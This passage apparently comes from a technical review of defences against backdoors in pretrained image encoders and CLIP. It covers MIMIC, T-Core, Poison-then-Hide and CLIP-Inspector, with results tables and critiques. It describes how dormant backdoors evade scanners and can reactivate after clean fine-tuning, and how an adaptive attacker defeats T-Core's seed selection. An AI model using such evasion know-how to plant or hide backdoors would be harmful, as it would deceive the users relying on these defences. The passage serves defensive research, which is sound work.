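Han, Song and colleagues describe three starting points for the student encoder in distillation. A copy of the suspect encoder is accurate but already contains the backdoor. Starting from random weights avoids this, but the student learns weaker representations from the small set of clean images. Briefly training a new encoder on those images before distillation gave the best balance between accuracy and removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning the teacher first also helped. Across their tests, distillation reduced clean accuracy by 6.35%.

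### MIMIC and mutual information

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, start from random weights and try to copy only the harmless part of the teacher. Their method, MIMIC, trains a student *f′* to minimise

distance between *f′(x)* and *f(x)* + *λ₁* × (contrastive loss of *f′*) + *λ₂* × Σ_l *β_l* ||*a_l(x) − a′_l(x)*||,

where *f* is the suspect encoder. For each layer *l*, the attention maps *a_l* and *a′_l* show which parts of the picture the teacher and student respond to. The weight *β_l* decides how closely the student must match the teacher in that layer.

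MIMIC sets these weights by the mutual information between a layer's output *X* and the final representation *Z*,

*I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)*,

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The larger the mutual information, the larger the layer's weight. Han and colleagues prove that this quantity never decreases from one layer to the next, and conclude that the encoder's harmless knowledge is mostly in the last layers.

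The theorem does not support that conclusion very well. It holds for any chain of layers and any inputs, including triggered ones, so it cannot distinguish harmless knowledge from the backdoor. Almost no mutual information was measured on triggered images, but this could be because those images all have nearly the same final representation, *Z*, and no layer can share much information with a variable that hardly changes.

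In an experiment on traffic signs, a student trained without the attention maps and layer weights had an attack success rate of 69.04%, compared with 1.36% for the full method. Imitating the teacher on clean images can therefore pass on a backdoor, even to a student that starts from random weights.

The next table gives averages over six pairs, each combining a pre-training dataset with a user's task. Every defence had 2,000 clean images. The defence in the fourth row trains the encoder to ignore the patch that DECREE found.

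| Defence | Attack success rate, BadEncoder | Clean accuracy, BadEncoder | Attack success rate, Saha's patch | Clean accuracy, Saha's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 76.3% | 50.7% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.5% | 68.2% | 16.9% | 70.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.0% | 69.6% | 20.5% | 70.4% |
| Unlearning DECREE's patch | 78.1% | 68.7% | 14.7% | 65.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.1% | 76.8% | 9.8% | 74.5% |

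Plain fine-tuning removed most of BadEncoder's effect, and adding pruning removed little more. The patch from DECREE was good enough to reveal the backdoor but not to remove it.

Cleaning a BadEncoder model with MIMIC raised clean accuracy by 6.6 and 7.5 percentage points on the two house-number tasks and lowered it by 2.0 to 3.8 points on the other four, so the average shows no loss. The remaining attack success rates, up to 18.05% on house numbers, may not reflect a backdoor, since encoders without a backdoor also had high rates on that dataset in Jia's tests.

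### When the user's data may also be poisoned

All these removal methods need a small set of clean images. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues consider a user who has no such set and lacks the resources to train a whole encoder. The encoder or the user's data may be poisoned, or both may be poisoned with the same trigger, for example by a dishonest supplier who provided both.

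Existing defences work poorly for a user who trains only the classifier on top of a fixed encoder. Many of them look for poisoned images whose representations stand out, but in this setting the representations of poisoned and clean images mix together. On CIFAR-10, one method found 71.92% of the images poisoned with a BadNets patch, but none of those poisoned with another kind of trigger.

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for what they can trust and build outwards from it. Their method, T-Core, has four steps.

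1. **Choose seed images.** In each class, T-Core groups the images by their activations in each of several layers, and keeps those that are in the largest group every time. This assumes that most images in the class are clean. Among these, it prefers images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer, and takes the best 1% of the class.
2. **Expand the seed set.** It trains a classifier on the rest of the data while giving the seed images random wrong labels. This interferes with what the classifier learns about clean images, so the images with the highest loss are almost all clean. They join the trusted set, and the process repeats until the set reaches 10% to 20% of the data.
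3. **Choose the encoder's channels.** T-Core deliberately damages the classifier's performance by changing only the encoder's normalisation settings, which rescale each layer's output. It then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel that restores accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps the roughly 90% of channels that contribute most to this recovery and resets the rest.
4. **Train the final model.** It trains the reset channels and a new classifier on the trusted images, and gradually adds more images that the model finds easy. For the last additions, it prefers images that remain hard to learn, because poisoned images tend to be learnt quickly. It stops at 90% of the data and never uses the rest.

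The seed images included no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests. The complete method brought the attack success rate below 10% under each of the three threats. It also kept both rates low when two independent attackers had poisoned the encoder and the data with different triggers. The whole process took 18 minutes and used about 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory on 50,000 images.

The effect on clean accuracy was less consistent. With a poisoned encoder and clean data, accuracy rose in nine of 17 tests, all on traffic signs or house numbers. It fell by 4 to 21 percentage points in the other eight, all on pictures of objects and animals. Zhang and colleagues say that T-Core improves accuracy in most cases, and they attribute the loss on STL-10 to the dataset having only 5,000 labelled images. But accuracy also fell in all three CIFAR-10 tests, where the user had 50,000.

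The gains seem to come from extra training rather than from cleaning. Zhang and colleagues also tested the channel selection alone, with a fifth of the user's data known to be clean. Across six BadEncoder tests, clean accuracy averaged 71.5% when the user had no defence and trained only a classifier. Removing the untrusted channels and training only a classifier lowered it to 61.5%, while also retraining those channels raised it to 83.4%. A fairer comparison would let the undefended user retrain a tenth of the encoder too.

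T-Core can also fail if the attacker knows how it chooses its seeds. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who also had access to the encoder and the user's data. After cleaning, the attack still succeeded 5.7% of the time with the faintest trigger and 92.5% of the time with the strongest, which could change each pixel by 16 steps out of 255.

### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Most of these tests end once the defence has run. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, whose backdoor is inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. But for three of the defences, they also measured the attack again after more clean training.

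Neither scanner detected the backdoor reliably. DECREE flagged none of the five released encoders and none of the five models fine-tuned from them. Neural Cleanse also flagged none of the released encoders. It flagged one of the fine-tuned models, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. The trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, whereas both scanners search for small patches.

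The table shows the results of trying to remove the backdoor from models for aerial scenes. Without a defence, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 87.1% with ResNet-50 and 60.4% with CLIP. A dash marks a figure that Jin and colleagues do not report or that means little because the user has not yet trained the classifier.

| Defence and model | Attack success rate after defence | Clean accuracy after defence | Attack success rate after more training | Clean accuracy after more training |
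|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, released encoder | – | – | 60.5% | 92.2% |
| Fine-Pruning, fine-tuned model | 20.1% | 61.7% | 47.6% | 92.4% |
| MIMIC, released encoder, clean reference | 0.3% | – | 19.9% | – |
| MIMIC, released encoder, pruned reference | 3.8% | – | 47.5% | – |
| MIMIC, fine-tuned model, clean reference | 0.3% | – | 6.7% | – |
| MIMIC, fine-tuned model, pruned reference | 2.9% | – | 25.1% | – |
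| MARTINI, ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
| CLIP-Inspector, CLIP | 2.2% | 95.1% | – | – |

Fine-Pruning and MIMIC looked much better before the extra training than after it, so a user who cleans an encoder and then fine-tunes it for a task could reactivate a backdoor that seemed to be gone. MIMIC's results varied widely between runs, but even with a clean reference encoder, the average attack success rate on released encoders rose from 0.3% before the extra training to 19.9% after it.

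However, Jin and colleagues changed MIMIC before testing it. In the original, the suspect encoder is the teacher and the student starts from random weights. Jin and colleagues instead used a reference encoder as the teacher and the suspect encoder as the student, so the student started with the backdoor already in its weights. Their test therefore does not show how well the original method would have worked. Their better results also depended on the user having a clean encoder of the same kind, which the user could simply use instead.

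MARTINI reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to label images with that trigger correctly. In a test by Jin and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by 30 percentage points without weakening the attack. They say they started from a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures exactly match those of the encoder before the attacker makes the backdoor inactive, so it is unclear which model they used.

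DeDe, the sixth defence, tries to reject triggered images as they arrive, without changing the model. With ResNet-50, only 17.7% of triggered images both passed the filter and received the target label, but the filter also rejected 79% of clean images. The attack succeeded on 95.6% of the triggered images that passed. With CLIP, the filter rejected 89% of clean images.

### CLIP-Inspector

The exception was CLIP-Inspector, which detected the backdoor in all five CLIP models and lowered the attack success rate to 2.2%, the chance level with 45 classes. Like Neural Cleanse, it takes each label in turn, but it searches for a faint change to the whole image instead of a patch. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, look for the change *δ* that maximises

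the average of *l_c(x + δ)* − max_{*k* ≠ *c*} *l_k(x + δ)*,

where *l_c* is the similarity between the image and the text for label *c*, and no pixel may change by more than 4/255. The difference is the margin between the label and its strongest rival. The search needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to the task.

For each label, the defender records how often the change works on other images and how easily the search found it, and combines the two into a score. If one label's score is at least two standard deviations above the average, the defender treats the model as backdoored. To repair it, the defender adds the change to clean, labelled images and trains the model to label them correctly.

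Jindal and colleagues designed this defense for a user who pays a company to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves the encoders fixed and trains a small network that adjusts the text for each image. In their tests, they detected 38 of 40 backdoored models and raised one false alarm on ten clean ones. The three errors were on datasets with classes that are hard to tell apart. Repairing the backdoored models lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% and barely affected clean accuracy, which was 80.6% before and 80.8% after.

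Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. With one false alarm among them, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A threshold of two standard deviations is also not very strict when there are many labels. If the scores for 50 labels were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed the threshold in about two thirds of clean models. The scores evidently exceeded it less often than that, but Jindal and colleagues still recommend calibrating the threshold on known models.

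Jin's test gives no figure for clean CLIP models, so it does not show how often the adapted version would raise false alarms. It also ends after the repair, whereas the tests of Fine-Pruning and MIMIC continued with more training on clean data. Like Neural Cleanse, the method needs a list of labels that includes the attacker's target label. Jindal's tests always included that label, and in Jin's test the user had already fine-tuned the model for a task that had it. A user who scans a general-purpose encoder before choosing a task would have to guess which labels to list.

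### How far to trust a clean result

A clean scan is more reassuring when the likely attacks are ones the scanner can detect. Suppose one in 100 downloadable encoders has a backdoor of the kind on which Feng and colleagues tested DECREE. At their detection rates, an encoder that passes the scan has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being backdoored. But if half of the backdoored encoders are of a kind that DECREE never detects, as in Jin's test, the chance is about 1 in 190. In the first case, only about 36% of the encoders that fail the scan have a backdoor, because clean encoders are so much more common.

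A user can reduce these risks by scanning again after fine-tuning, when the labels are known and a dormant backdoor may have become active. Yao and colleagues found that retraining the early layers also removes some backdoors. Neither step helps much against a trigger that works even on clean encoders, such as the optimised one that Chen and colleagues examined.

These studies also do not show how common tampered encoders are outside research. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only a limited number of backdoored encoders were public, and they made their own for the tests. The other detection and removal results in this section also come from backdoors that researchers planted, so they measure only how defences perform against known attacks.
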